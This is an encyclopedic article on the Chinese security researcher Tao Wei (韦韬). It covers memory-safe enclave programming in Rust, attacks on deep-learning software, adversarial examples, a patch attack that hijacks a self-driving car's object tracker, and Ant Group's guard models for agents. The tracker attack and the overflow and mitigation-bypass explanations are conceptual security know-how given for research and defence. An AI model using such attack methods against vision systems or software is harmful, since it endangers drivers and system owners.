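# Tao Wei (韦韬) on trustworthy and secure AI in Chinese industry

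## Tao Wei's career and his case for memory-safe systems

Tao Wei (韦韬, who also publishes as Lenx Wei) is a Chinese computer-security researcher and executive. He chairs Ant Cryptographic Computing (蚂蚁密算), a subsidiary of Ant Group, the company behind the payment service Alipay, and has served as Ant Group's vice-president and chief technology security officer. He works on building computer systems that keep working as intended when they are attacked or when one of their own parts is unreliable. He has argued for software that cannot corrupt its own memory, for testing AI models against attack, for computing on data that stays encrypted, and for running language models inside programs that check their work. His views matter in Chinese industry largely because he has been in a position to act on them, and teams at Baidu and then at Ant turned them into working software.

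Wei began his career in academia, as an associate professor at Peking University and a visiting project scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, according to Black Hat's *Tao Wei*, a security conference's speaker page from his next job. The page credits a team he led with the first four papers from China at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the field's top conferences, and with a special recognition award in the 2012 BlueHat Prize contest for a fast way of hardening software. At Berkeley he helped organise BitBlaze, a program-analysis group, according to InfoconDB's *Dr. Wei (Lenx) Tao*. By 2014 he had moved to FireEye, an American security company, where he led research on mobile phones. By May 2018 he was chief security scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company. HITB GSEC's *Dr. Tao Wei Chief Security Scientist, Baidu*, a 2019 conference page, lists him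 as head of Baidu's X-Lab. He then moved to Ant Group.

His current position at Ant Group is less clear. Press reports in May 2026 still called him its chief technology security officer. In September, *蚂蚁密算韦韬：企业AI进不了生产，卡点不在模型*, an article on the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体, named him only as chairman of Ant Cryptographic Computing. *韦韬：AI不只是工具 正成为通用智力引擎*, published on 1 October 2026 by the financial site 新浪财经, added a guest professorship at Peking University but again listed no position at Ant Group. Neither article reports a departure, and the missing title is only weak evidence of one.

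### How a memory error becomes an attack

A C or C++ program manages its own memory. The programmer decides how many bytes to set aside for a value and when to give them back, and the language does not check that later reads and writes stay inside those bytes. Take a program that keeps a user's name next to a flag for administrators:

```
char name[16];
bool isAdmin = false;
strcpy(name, input);
if (isAdmin) { /* privileged operations */ }
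```

The program reserves sixteen bytes for the name and then copies in whatever the user typed, however long. If the compiler has placed the flag directly after the name, the seventeenth character a user types overwrites `isAdmin`. This is called a buffer overflow. The flag no longer holds zero, so the program reads it as true and runs the privileged operations without requiring a password.

Wei co-wrote two overviews of such errors. *SoK: Eternal War in Memory*, a 2013 survey by Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, called memory corruption one of the oldest problems in computer security and reported that real attacks could defeat every protection then in use. The magazine article that followed (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2014), from which the `isAdmin` flag is taken, breaks every such attack into steps. First a pointer (a stored memory address) becomes invalid, and then the program uses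 it. If the pointer refers to memory outside its intended object, the result is a spatial error, as in the overflow above. If the program has already released the object, the pointer is "dangling" and the result is a temporal error. Another object may now occupy the same bytes, in which case the program will read the new contents as if they were the old.

The consequences depend on which bytes the attacker reaches. Overwriting a return address, the location where execution resumes after a function finishes, lets the attacker choose what the processor does next. Overwriting a flag or a user ID changes the program's decisions even though its code still runs as written. Reading through a bad pointer can leak cryptographic keys.

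Three defences were widely used when the article appeared, and there are known ways to bypass each. Stack cookies place a secret value in front of the return address, so an overflow has to change the secret before it reaches the address, but an attacker who can write directly to a chosen memory location can avoid the cookie. Processors can block the execution of any memory that a program can also write to. This stops attackers from injecting code, but they can still string together fragments of code that the program already contains. Randomising the layout of memory hides where those fragments are, but a single leaked address can reveal the layout. These defences are popular because they slow programs only slightly (under 1 percent for cookies, under 10 percent on average for randomisation). None of them would stop the seventeen-character name, which touches no return address, injects no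 code and relies only on the distance between two neighbouring variables.

Full memory safety would stop a memory-corruption attack at the first step. Yet in 2014 Wei and his co-authors called rewriting all vulnerable software in safer languages "unrealistic", given the billions of lines of C and C++ in use, and turned to automatic protections for existing programs. His later work at Baidu depended on finding an area where that objection was weaker.

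### Why an enclave does not protect itself

That place was the enclave, also known as a trusted execution environment (TEE). On an ordinary computer, the operating system can read every program's memory, so anyone who rents a cloud server has to trust its owner. An enclave is a region of the processor whose memory the hardware shields from the operating system and the machine's owner. Intel's version, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), splits an application into an untrusted part that runs outside the enclave and a trusted part that runs inside it and accepts calls only through entry points the developer has listed.

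A distant customer still needs to know that the enclave is running the right code. Remote attestation lets the customer check this. The chip measures the code as it loads and signs the measurement, and the customer compares the measurement with the expected one before sending anything confidential. The customer and the enclave can then establish a shared secret for an encrypted connection.

Attestation identifies the code in an enclave but doesn't check it for flaws. If the enclave contains the overflow described above, the chip will still correctly sign the measurement of the flawed program. An attacker who controls the server cannot read the enclave's memory directly, but can send a malformed input through a permitted entry point that makes the enclave's own code read that memory for them.

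*Towards Memory Safe Enclave Programming with Rust-SGX* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which Wei co-wrote with his Baidu team and researchers at two American universities, describes attacks of this sort that researchers had already carried out. Dark-ROP (2017) exploited a memory bug inside an enclave and used the way SGX handles exceptions to learn which fragments of hidden code were useful. It depended on a fixed memory layout. SGX-Shield, a defence from the same year, randomised that layout but left Intel's runtime library in place. The Guard's Dilemma, a 2018 attack, took its code fragments from that library and did not even need control of the operating system.

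Enclaves were also new and had few old programs to support, so developers could write enclave software in a memory-safe language from the beginning, as Wang and colleagues argue.

### The Rust SGX SDK, layer by layer

They chose Rust, which gives programmers C-like control of the machine and enforces memory safety mostly at compile time. Every object in memory has one owner, and Rust frees the object when its owner goes out of scope. Many variables can borrow an object at once to read it, but a variable that borrows it to write must be the only borrower. A program that breaks these rules does not compile, which prevents dangling pointers, and runtime checks catch out-of-range indexes. Rust's `unsafe` keyword lets programmers bypass the checks to work with hardware or other languages, and marks those places for reviewers.

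Baidu released its Rust SGX SDK, a toolkit for writing enclave programs, in 2017. It has three layers.

The bottom layer is Intel's toolkit, written in C, C++ and assembly. Baidu's team kept it because it contained fast cryptography and working attestation, but they did not try to verify it because the code base was too large. Developers see the top layer, which consists of Rust versions of Intel's functions and Rust's standard library, adapted to run inside an enclave. The adapted library accounts for 35,214 of the project's 45,496 lines. The security argument depends on the middle layer, because every call from Rust into Intel's code passes through it.

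The difficulty there is that C and Rust keep memory in order by different means, and a careless connection breaks both. The team read through Intel's manual by hand and found that its functions never release, or hold on to, memory belonging to the caller. Three dangers remained. Some Intel functions create an object and expect the caller to hand it back later, so the middle layer wraps each such object in a Rust type that hands it back automatically when its owner goes out of scope. A program might also confuse one kind of Intel object with another; the layer therefore gives each kind its own "handle", which Rust code can compare or pass along but cannot look inside. Finally, many cryptographic functions take a bare address and a separate length, and nothing forces the two to agree. The layer joins them into one value, written bytes(*n*, *b*, *e*), where *n* is the current address and *b*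 and *e* mark where the permitted region begins and ends. Moving the address by *m* succeeds only if

*b* ≤ *n* + *m* < *e*

and otherwise the program fails safely.

Wang and colleagues then prove that this design works in a small model language containing just these operations. They show, by induction on the structure of a program, that a well-typed program which starts in a consistent state either stops at a failed check or produces a value of the correct type, and leaves memory consistent. The proof assumes that Intel's code is correct and that the Rust compiler prevents temporal errors. It covers the design of the binding but not the code that implements it. In some speed-critical functions, the code departs from the model by building objects in place where the model would allocate fresh memory; the team checked those places by hand.

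The team compared the speed of their versions of Intel's functions with that of the originals, running each a million times. The table gives some of the average times in microseconds.

| Operation | Intel toolkit | Rust SGX SDK | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call into the enclave | 3.26 | 3.34 | +2.5% |
| Call out of the enclave | 2.78 | 2.83 | +1.8% |
| Get a key | 2.21 | 2.33 | +5.4% |
| Verify an attestation report | 2.93 | 3.06 | +4.4% |
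| Encrypt ("seal") 1 byte for storage | 3.58 | 3.46 | −3.4% |
| Seal 100,000 bytes | 33.76 | 33.67 | −0.3% |

The paper's headline figure is an overhead of less than 5 percent. The overhead calculated from the printed times is slightly higher for fetching a key, though rounding could explain the difference. Sealing got faster because the team had rewritten Intel's sealing functions in Rust after finding that the C originals broke the team's safety rules.

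These figures measure single calls and do not show how a whole enclave program in Rust compares with the same program in C. The paper rejects that comparison because it would mainly compare compilers. Instead, it compares whole programs built with its own toolkit and with a rival Rust toolkit from the company Fortanix. Only five of ten standard benchmarks ran, because the others needed multithreading or a library that SGX lacked. On those five, Fortanix's toolkit was slower by 8 to 54 percent according to the text, and by about 5 to 54 percent according to the printed times.

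Use by outsiders is better evidence that the toolkit was practical. A team from the French research organisation CEA, none of whom had worked on the toolkit, used it to win a 2017 contest in analysing genomes inside enclaves. Their computation took 7 seconds, while the next fastest team with fully correct answers took 50. Much of that lead may be due to CEA's algorithm, but using Rust evidently did not put the team at a disadvantage.

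The enclave still contains a good deal of unsafe code, including Intel's toolkit, a C standard library, and `unsafe` sections of Rust's own standard library that the team did not verify. Developers can also add `unsafe` code of their own. Wang and colleagues acknowledge all this and say they traded some security for practical engineering. Fortanix did without Intel's toolkit, but relied on the untrusted system outside the enclave for whatever the enclave could not do by itself.

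### Hybrid memory safety

Wei turned this compromise into a general principle. In May 2018 he spoke at DEF CON China, a hacker conference. His slides, *From Memory Safety to Non-bypassable Security* (Wei, 2018), list safe languages alongside the unsafe parts each depends on: Java has its virtual machine, Python its C libraries, and Go its assembly code. He concluded that pure memory safety was impractical for real applications and proposed a hybrid architecture with three rules. Unsafe components must not taint safe ones, above all through public interfaces and shared data structures. Unsafe components should be as small as possible and separate from the safe ones. Whoever deploys the system should mark the unsafe components explicitly and be ready to upgrade them.

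The Rust SGX SDK follows the first rule closely, since that is the whole purpose of its middle layer. It follows the second less well because Intel's toolkit, though separate, is not small, and the team cited its size as the reason for not verifying it.

Wei took this trouble because of AI. Deep-learning frameworks had memory bugs like other software, and he thought the systems built on them had fewer ways to limit the damage. A company can surround a vulnerable server with further defences, while a smart-home device has few. A browser can crash when it detects an attack, since the user loses only a tab, but a self-driving car cannot do the same. The Chinese word 安全 (anquan) means both safety (the absence of accidents) and security (resistance to attackers). In the car the two conflict, because a software crash that keeps an attacker out may kill the passenger.

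Baidu's X-Lab applied the rules to a family of open-source projects. MesaLock Linux, which InfoconDB lists among the projects Wei initiated or directed, was "a memory-safe Linux distribution". The Linux kernel was written in C at the time, so the phrase makes sense only in the hybrid sense. MesaLink was a library for encrypted internet connections, and MesaPy was a version of Python. MesaTEE, short for Memory Safe TEE, combined the hybrid approach with SGX in a platform for confidential computing.

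The project's documentation, MesaTEE, argues that proving existing enclave software correct would take too much work, since verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took at least eight person-years. Rewriting the software in Rust takes much less, it argues, and where a rewrite is too slow, the hybrid rules contain the code that remains. The same document quotes Wei as saying that the model "has revolutionized memory safety for systems at the software architecture level". The quote is launch publicity, and the document gives no measurements to support it. Wang and colleagues make more modest claims about the central technique, which they trace to CCured, an earlier system for making C programs safe, and to work on connecting Java safely to C.

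Baidu donated MesaTEE to the Apache Software Foundation, which in 2019 accepted the project into its incubator, the entry stage for donated projects. MesaTEE was renamed Teaclave there.

### What memory safety leaves open

Wei never presented memory safety as sufficient, and one of his own attacks shows why. At the Black Hat conference in 2014, he and his then colleague Yulong Zhang demonstrated an attack on Android phones through the advertising code inside popular apps. The ads arrived over unencrypted connections and could call Java functions in the app. An attacker on the network could therefore insert a script that used reflection, a Java feature for looking up functions by name, to reach the function that runs system commands. The attacker could read the phone's location, wait until it was in a chief executive's office, for example, and then take photographs. Java is memory-safe, and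 the attack used no memory error but relied on programmers having allowed the components too much access.

Wei's slides also put SQL injection and integer overflow in blockchain contracts in the same class. In SQL injection, a program inserts a user's text into a database command and the database runs it. In an integer overflow, a number exceeds its maximum and wraps round to a small one. Rust alone would not prevent SQL injection, or a payment routine that fails to check whether the customer owns the account.

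His answer was non-bypassable security, a principle he credits to MILS (Multiple Independent Levels of Security), an older architecture for high-assurance systems. It requires that no path through a system bypass critical checks, such as authentication, authorisation and the writing of audit records. Wei added a way to verify this by machine. An analyst marks the program's sources, where input arrives, and its sinks, where sensitive operations happen, such as database changes. A tool then follows every possible path from a source to a sink and rejects the program if any path misses a checkpoint.

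Memory safety comes first in this scheme because a single overflow in a C program can send the processor almost anywhere, including along paths that aren't visible in the source code. A memory-safe program has no such hidden paths, so a tool may be able to list all the paths the program can take.

Indirect calls make this analysis difficult. A program often chooses which function to call only while it is running, so a tool that reads the code beforehand must guess. Wei points out that no analysis can guarantee both that it catches every real bypass and that it raises no false alarms, and he accepts the false alarms. The programmer then has to change the design until they stop. Suppose a function for displaying a record and a function for deleting one have the same type, meaning that they take and return the same kinds of data. As far as the tool can tell, an indirect call meant for the first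 could reach the second without passing the permission check. If the programmer gives the delete function its own type, the call can no longer reach it, and the tool stops raising the alarm.

The idea is clear and the order of work is sensible, but the 2018 slides describe a method and report no trial of it. Whether the method is practical depends on how many false alarms it would produce in a large program and how much redesign they would force. It also secures only the route that requests take through the checkpoints, so a checkpoint with the wrong rule will apply it to every request. Wei left verification of the data passing through the checkpoints, where SQL injection and integer overflow occur, to a later stage.

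The scheme does not prevent hardware leaks. An operating system that cannot read an enclave's memory can still observe which pages of memory the enclave touches and how it affects the processor's cache. If those patterns depend on a secret key, an observer who watches long enough can work out the key, whether the program is written in Rust or C. Wang and colleagues treat these side channels as a separate problem, and their design does not protect against physical tampering with the machine. One reason they gave for keeping Intel's C and assembly in the cryptographic code was that rewriting it in Rust might open new side channels.

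## Attacks on AI models, trustworthy AI, and AI as a security tool

An attacker can make an AI system fail through flaws in its software or through inputs that mislead the model. Wei opened his 2018 talk on memory safety with flaws in TensorFlow, Caffe and Torch, three popular frameworks for building neural networks. He said an attacker could use these flaws to stop the system, change its answers or take over the machine.

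### Flaws in the software around the model

The research behind that slide came from another group, at the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 and two American universities. *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes an AI application as three layers. The top layer, which developers mostly see, holds their own code and the trained model. The middle layer is the framework, and the bottom layer contains the libraries the framework uses to open images, decode sound and multiply matrices. The framework Caffe had about 127,000 lines of its own code but depended on 137 libraries.

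Fifteen of the flaws the group found are listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. All fifteen are in supporting libraries, eleven of them in the image library OpenCV, so the phrase "TensorFlow vulnerabilities" is slightly inaccurate. In one case, OpenCV set aside 1,024 bytes for a bitmap image's colour table but took the number of colours from the file, so a file that specified too many made OpenCV write past the end of the table. Xiao and colleagues used such an image to open a remote command line on a machine running one of Caffe's sample programs. They also point out that an attacker who can write to memory could overwrite the model's answer.

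Memory safety would stop the bitmap attack but not all fifteen flaws. A function in NumPy, a Python mathematics library, looped forever when it received an empty list, so a specially made sound file could hang a TensorFlow program without any memory error. Bugs in the model's own calculations are hard to find with fuzzers, tools that try many inputs and track which code each one reaches, because almost every image takes the same path through a neural network.

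Baidu's security researchers were still looking for flaws in TensorFlow three years after Wei's talk. *AIModel-Mutator* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared online collections of ready-made models to app stores. Downloading a stranger's model carries a similar risk to installing a stranger's app, because the framework has to read whatever the file contains.

### How a small change to an input changes the answer

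An adversarial example can work even if the software has no bugs. Let *f* be the model, *x* an input, *y* the correct answer and *L* the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for a change *d* that solves

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *d*), *y*) subject to ‖*d*‖ ≤ *ε*

where *ε* limits the size of the change. Training a model uses the gradient of the loss (the direction in which it changes fastest) to adjust the model's weights until the loss falls. The attacker leaves the weights alone and uses the gradient to adjust the input until the loss rises.

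Many tiny changes to an image can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a model adds up 150,000 pixel values, roughly the number in a small colour image, and gives each a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the total, no single pixel looks different, but the total rises by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15. Real networks are more complex than this sum, and *面向深度学习系统的对抗样本攻击与防御* (2018), a Chinese overview of the field, lists this linear account as one of several competing explanations. It traces the discovery of adversarial examples to Szegedy and colleagues in 2013. It also distinguishes untargeted attacks, in which any wrong answer will do, from targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the wrong answer.

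### Hijacking a car's object tracker

In 2018 Wei co-wrote an attack on self-driving cars, presented at Black Hat Europe, that used a sticker to hide an object from the car's detector. He also co-wrote *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019), which looked at what happens after detection and showed why hiding the object was rarely enough.

A detector draws a box around each object in a single video frame. Because detectors make mistakes, driving software passes the boxes to a tracker, which estimates each object's position and velocity and uses them to predict where its box will be in the next frame. The tracker matches these predictions to the newly detected boxes by how much they overlap, then corrects each estimate using the matched box. This method of predicting and correcting is called a Kalman filter.

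Two thresholds limit the effect of the detector's mistakes. The tracker adds a new object only after the detector has seen it in *H* frames, and drops an old one only after *R* frames without a match. For video at 30 frames per second, the commonly recommended values are *H* = 6 and *R* = 60. The tracker therefore never adds a phantom car that appears in only one frame, and if a real car disappears for one frame, the tracker keeps it and predicts its position from its last known velocity. To make the tracker drop a real car by hiding it, an attacker would have to fool the detector for 60 frames in a row, or two seconds.

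Jia and colleagues instead feed the tracker a false measurement. A patch on the back of the target car suppresses the true box and creates a similar one, shifted slightly to the side. The attacker chooses the shift *s* by solving

maximise *M*(box + *s*, track) subject to *M* ≤ *λ*

where *M* measures the mismatch between the false box and the tracker's prediction, and *λ* is the largest mismatch the tracker will accept. A further condition keeps the false box close to the patch, where changed pixels have the most influence. The tracker accepts the box as the same car and concludes that the car is moving sideways.

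When the attack stops, the detector detects the car correctly again, but the tracker's prediction has drifted too far to match it. The false track can survive for up to 60 frames, and the tracker takes six frames to give the real car a new track. If the patch is on a parked car, the victim's software may register a vehicle cutting in and brake hard. A patch on the car ahead may make that car seem to leave the lane and then vanish for a fifth of a second.

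The team drew 100 random clips from Berkeley Deep Drive, a public collection of driving video, and picked 20 by hand, ten for each scenario. They attacked YOLOv3, a widely used detector, combined with a standard tracker. An attack counted as successful if the tracker could not match the real car to any existing track once the attack had ended. Hijacking succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time when three consecutive frames were fooled. Fooling a single frame was enough in 50 percent of cases at one tracker setting and 30 percent at another. The earlier hiding attack, from the paper Wei co-wrote, succeeded at most about 25 percent of the time before the 60-frame limit.

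The near-perfect figure assumes that the patch has fooled the detector in those three frames. In the best road test the team cites, other researchers fooled a detector 72 percent of the time at 30 km/h. If frames were independent, that rate would give three successes in a row about 37 percent of the time, and sixty in a row about three times in a billion. So hijacking has a real advantage even with an unreliable patch. However, the team only altered recorded video and printed no patches, and its method needs access to the detector's gradients. It did not connect the tracker to software that steers or brakes, so the crashes it describes are plausible but untested.

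The study also illustrates the two meanings of 安全, safety and security. The tracker's tolerance for error is a safety feature designed for a detector that fails at random. When an attacker causes an error deliberately, the prediction step that smooths over accidental mistakes carries that error forward for two seconds.

The study came early in this research. *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (2021) extended such attacks to systems that track pedestrians. Robustness remains unsolved. The abstract of a 2025 talk, *Harnessing Robust Statistics for Trustworthy AI*, still describes machine learning as "notably vulnerable" to natural and adversarial changes. By 2026, companies were also guarding language models against hostile instructions hidden in text.

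### Four properties, and a conflict between two of them

Ant Group describes trustworthy AI in terms of robustness, explainability, privacy and fairness, which are only some of the properties that affect whether an AI system deserves trust. In *可信人工智能系统的质量属性与实践*, 李, 刘 and colleagues reviewed 34 earlier surveys and identified 21 such properties. They found that research had concentrated on privacy and 安全性 (safety or security) and had neglected most of the others.

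In a payment system, robustness means that a fraudster cannot get a stolen payment approved by adjusting its size, timing or destination. A tester can measure this by altering known frauds in ways that would still make money and counting how many are approved. For image models, the attack toolbox *Advbox* (2020) includes a benchmark, Perceptron, that applies noise, blur, rotation and simulated bad weather as well as deliberate attacks.

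Explainability matters most when a lender refuses a loan and the applicant asks why. A tester can change the factor the explanation names and see whether the decision changes. If it doesn't, the explanation was probably wrong. Privacy covers the personal data that goes into a model and what the finished model reveals. One test is whether an outsider can tell from the model's answers that a particular person's records were in the training data. Testing fairness requires choosing a measure. A lender can compare approval rates across groups for all applicants or only for those who would have repaid, and the two comparisons can give different results.

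Ant has its own testing tools, 蚁鉴 (Yijian) and, for large language models, 蚁天鉴 (Yitianjian). Help Net Security's *Ant Group* lists an AI security launch among three initiatives meant to make "trusted AI" more accessible. A robustness score from any such tool means little unless the company publishes which attacks it tried and how large a change it allowed.

Explainability and robustness can conflict. Suppose a fraud model gives a payment 2 points for an unfamiliar device, 3 for a new recipient and 1 for every 1,000 yuan, and blocks anything that scores 8 or more. A payment of 4,000 yuan from a new device to a new recipient scores 9. An honest customer whose payment fails deserves to know why, and the full explanation is those three numbers. A fraudster who receives the same explanation will split the payment into two halves, which each score 7 and go through. In a model this simple, the explanation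 is the gradient, which an attacker needs to choose *d*. A company can give only the main reason, which makes the explanation less complete, or add up payments over a day before scoring them, which makes the model harder to explain.

Wei's own statements cover the four properties unevenly. His research is about robustness. On privacy, the headline of a 2026 video-podcast clip from 赛博对话, *韦韬：AI 账号泄露 比银行卡被盗更可怕*, attributes to him the view that a leaked AI account is more frightening than a stolen bank card. The accompanying text doesn't explain why, but it reports him saying that people confide in AI about their feelings. He has said little in public about explainability or fairness. In September 2026, he used "trusted" (可信) to mean something closer to fitness for work. According to 钛媒体, he told an audience in Hangzhou that companies needed trustworthy production capability as well as smarter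 models, and named sensitive data and gaps in professional knowledge as obstacles.

Others at Ant have taken a similar approach now that AI agents, language models that act on a user's behalf, are beginning to make payments. 财经网's *蚂蚁大安全CTO陈亮：智能体商业规模化落地时，安全需要解决的核心问题是信任* (2026) reports that Chen Liang, a technology chief in Ant's security business, thinks trust depends on whether an agent understands what the user wants, stays within its authority, remains controllable and leaves a record. A customer may not be present when an agent pays, so Ant has to verify the agent's identity and limits as well as the customer's. By Ant's count, more than a million agents had connected to its system for this, and 110,000 of them were active.

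### Protecting AI, and defending systems with it

Security for AI means protecting models and the systems around them, while AI for security means using models to defend other software. Wei's 2018 talk and the tracking study concern security for AI. Less of his public record concerns AI for security, although his company has applied its High-Order Program framework to intrusion detection. Most of Ant's recent announcements in either area come from its AI安全实验室, which the English-language press calls its AI Safety Lab, though much of the lab's work is security.

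钛媒体's *蚂蚁集团AI安全实验室登顶CyberGym榜单，漏洞验证成功率98.5%* reports that Ant's AI security lab took first place in September 2026 on CyberGym, a benchmark that asks AI systems to produce inputs that trigger known software flaws. The lab's system combined Ant's own model with others, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max, and succeeded in 98.5 percent of cases. A flaw like OpenCV's bitmap overflow is a natural target for such a system. Defenders can use a working trigger to confirm that a bug is real and that a repair has fixed it, but attackers can use the same trigger. Because the benchmark tests known flaws, the score is weaker evidence of how many unknown ones the system would find.

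TechNode's *Ant Group unveils AI safety models for agents and multimodal systems* (2026) describes SingGuard-NSFA, an open-source model that looks for hostile instructions, data theft and misuse of permissions before an agent acts. TechNode credits the lab and does not mention Wei.

A separate guard model has to read everything again, which takes extra time and computing power, and if it waits for the full answer, its warning may come too late. SingProbe, which the lab released in September 2026, instead uses the internal values the model has already computed as it writes. From these it produces running scores for the user's intent, the safety of the answer and the risk that the model is making things up, so the application can stop or restart the answer partway through. According to Ant's own measurements, reported in 智东西's *蚂蚁开源大模型安全内生护栏SingProbe Infra，已适配29个主流开源模型* (2026), SingProbe adds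 less than 0.5 percent overhead during text generation. It also detected unsafe answers better than the public rivals chosen for comparison, and invented answers about as well.

Ant had already put checks inside ordinary running software with the security parallel aspect (安全平行切面), a design Wei has promoted there. The name comes from aspect-oriented programming, which keeps in one place the code that many parts of a program need, such as logging. A security engineer picks a point in the program, for instance every call to the function that runs system commands, and writes a check for it. In a language such as Java, a tool can rewrite that function as it loads, or while the program is running, so that it runs the check first. The security and payment teams can then each update their own code without changing the other's.

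The design suits the problem Wei demonstrated on Android in 2014, when a script from an advertisement reached the command function by an indirect route. A check inside the function runs whatever route the call takes, and can block calls from advertising code. His 2018 scheme was meant to prove, before a program ran, that every path passed through a checkpoint. Placing the check inside the function makes much of that proof unnecessary. But this design protects only the functions someone has listed, and C code underneath Java can reach the operating system without calling any of them. Each check also slows every call it guards, and a faulty check can break every service that includes it.

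## How ciphertext computing lets companies use data they cannot see

Checks inside a company's own software protect its data only while the data stays there, and many useful calculations need data from several organisations. An insurer pricing a motor policy would like to combine records about the driver, the car and past claims, which different companies hold. A hospital training a diagnostic model may have too few cases, and a bank judging a borrower may want public records. All of these organisations hesitate to supply their own data, because once they hand over a copy, they can no longer tell who reads it or what it is used for.

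Companies have similar doubts about AI models in the cloud. 科技行者's *智能体规模化商用，蚂蚁密算如何为企业补上安全一环？* (2026) is based on a briefing by Wei and Liu Qianwei (刘前伟), the president of Ant Cryptographic Computing. According to the article, companies ask where the provider stores the text they send, who actually runs the service, and whether the text will be used to train a later model. The provider can give assurances in a contract, but the customer can do little to check them.

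### Adding and multiplying hidden numbers

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. *SecretFlow-SPU* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to a 1980s puzzle about two millionaires who want to compare their wealth without revealing it. One basic technique is secret sharing, which splits each number into random pieces.

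Suppose one hospital has recorded 30 cases of a rare side effect and another has recorded 45, and they want the total. They use two servers run by different organisations and work modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits of any result. The first hospital sends a randomly chosen 82 to server A and 48 to server B, because 82 + 48 = 130, which leaves 30. The second hospital splits its 45 into 17 and 28.

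| | Server A | Server B | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital's number | 82 | 48 | 30 |
| Second hospital's number | 17 | 28 | 45 |
| Total | 99 | 76 | 75 |

Each server adds the two numbers it holds and announces only the total. The totals, 99 and 76, add up to 175, and dropping the hundred leaves the correct answer, 75. Neither server saw an input. Server A's 82 doesn't help it guess the 30, because each number from 0 to 99 matches exactly one possible second share, and all those shares are equally likely.

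This protection fails if the two servers' operators pool their shares, which lets them recover both inputs. The answer can also reveal an input, since the first hospital can subtract its own 30 from 75 and learn the other's 45. With ten hospitals, subtraction would give only the sum of the other nine inputs.

The servers can add without communicating, but they cannot multiply that way. The product of 30 and 45 is (82 + 48) × (17 + 28), which includes 82 × 28 and 48 × 17, and each of those needs one number from each server. A common solution uses random numbers prepared in advance. Call the two inputs *a* and *b*. The servers hold shares of two random numbers, *u* and *v*, and of their product *w*, but neither server knows any of the three. They reveal to each other only the differences *d* = *a* − *u* and *e* = *b* − *v*, which look random because *u* and *v* are. Then

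*ab* = *w* + *dv* + *eu* + *de*

and because both servers now know *d* and *e*, each can work out its share of the answer alone. If *u* is 12 and *v* is 7, then *w* is 84, *d* is 18 and *e* is 38. The formula gives 84 + 126 + 456 + 684 = 1,350, which is 30 × 45. Real systems use a modulus much larger than 100, so that a product of this size does not lose its leading digits.

Every multiplication of two secret numbers therefore uses up fresh random numbers and requires the servers to exchange messages. The servers can send the messages for many independent multiplications together, but not when each multiplication needs the result of the previous one. Over a network with a round trip of 20 milliseconds, the servers would spend 200 seconds waiting during a chain of 10,000 dependent multiplications. An ordinary processor would finish the same chain in well under a millisecond.

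Machine learning adds more work. Comparing two numbers usually means converting their shares into another form, which takes more messages. Decimals need an extra trimming step after each multiplication, and many of the functions inside a neural network have to be approximated with additions and multiplications. *PUMA* (2023) reported that LLaMA-7B, a small language model by current standards, could generate one token (a word or part of one) in five minutes under MPC.

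### SecretFlow's plain and secret devices

Ant Group released SecretFlow (隐语), its open-source framework for this kind of work, in 2022. SecretFlow's project page lists five methods, including MPC and the enclaves Wei worked on at Baidu. In federated learning, each party trains a model on its own data and shares only the model updates. Homomorphic encryption computes directly on encrypted numbers. Differential privacy adds random noise to results so that no single person's record changes them noticeably, which helps when the result itself would reveal too much.

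SecretFlow presents these methods to programmers as devices. A plain device is one party's computer, working on data that the party can read. A secret device works on data in protected form and may consist of several computers in different organisations. The programmer marks which device runs each function.

Ma and colleagues, who all worked at Ant, demonstrate this with the millionaires' puzzle. Alice and Bob each produce numbers on their own computers. The function that picks the larger number runs on the SPU (secure processing unit), a virtual device spread across several machines. The SPU receives the inputs as secret shares and keeps the result in shares until the program reveals it. A company can thus clean and sort its own records at ordinary speed on a plain device, and use the slower MPC only when it combines its data with someone else's.

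The SPU also spares programmers from learning cryptography. It uses XLA, a Google compiler, to turn an ordinary machine-learning program into a graph of mathematical operations. It then marks the secret values and rearranges the operations to reduce communication. Ma and colleagues trained four neural networks on a standard set of handwritten digits and compared the SPU with three other MPC frameworks. The SPU was faster in 23 of 24 settings, and up to 4.1 times faster than one of them over a long-distance network.

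Those results compare MPC systems with one another, not with plaintext (unencrypted) computing. SecretFlow's documentation, *SPU (Secure Processing Unit)*, describes the device as relatively slow, with high latency. *A Pragmatic Comparison of Cryptographic Computation Technologies for Machine Learning* (2026), a study by researchers outside Ant, nevertheless used the SPU for its MPC tests and called it the only MPC framework for machine learning whose developers had not abandoned it.

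The SPU's protection depends on which protocol the user selects. One option, ABY3, assumes that most parties are honest and that all of them follow the rules, though some may try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. It is not designed to protect against a party that deliberately sends false messages.

### From upload to release

Wei objects that the older methods are slow. At a Shanghai conference in September 2024, he also argued that they protect individual computations but fall short when data passes through many steps, as it does in large organisations. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Ant Group launches secure computing platform at Shanghai conference* (2024) reports his alternative, ciphertext computing (密态计算), which Ant's English texts call "cryptographic computing". The method combines cryptography, trusted hardware and system security to protect the whole chain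 of steps. Control over data would then depend on who holds the keys instead of whose network the data is in.

A data owner, such as a hospital, first negotiates a key with a trusted key system. It then encrypts its records and uploads them to what Ant calls a data security domain. Before any program there can use the records, the hospital can check the environment by remote attestation, which gives signed proof of which code is running. Only an environment that passes gets access. The check goes layer by layer, from the hardware and operating system up to the virtual machine, the application on the graphics processor (GPU) and the settings of the AI model.

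The computation takes place inside enclaves on ordinary processors or GPUs. The data stays encrypted on the network, on disk and in memory outside the enclave, but the processor decrypts it to work on it, so the name "ciphertext computing" can mislead. In MPC, by contrast, no machine except the owner's holds the readable input.

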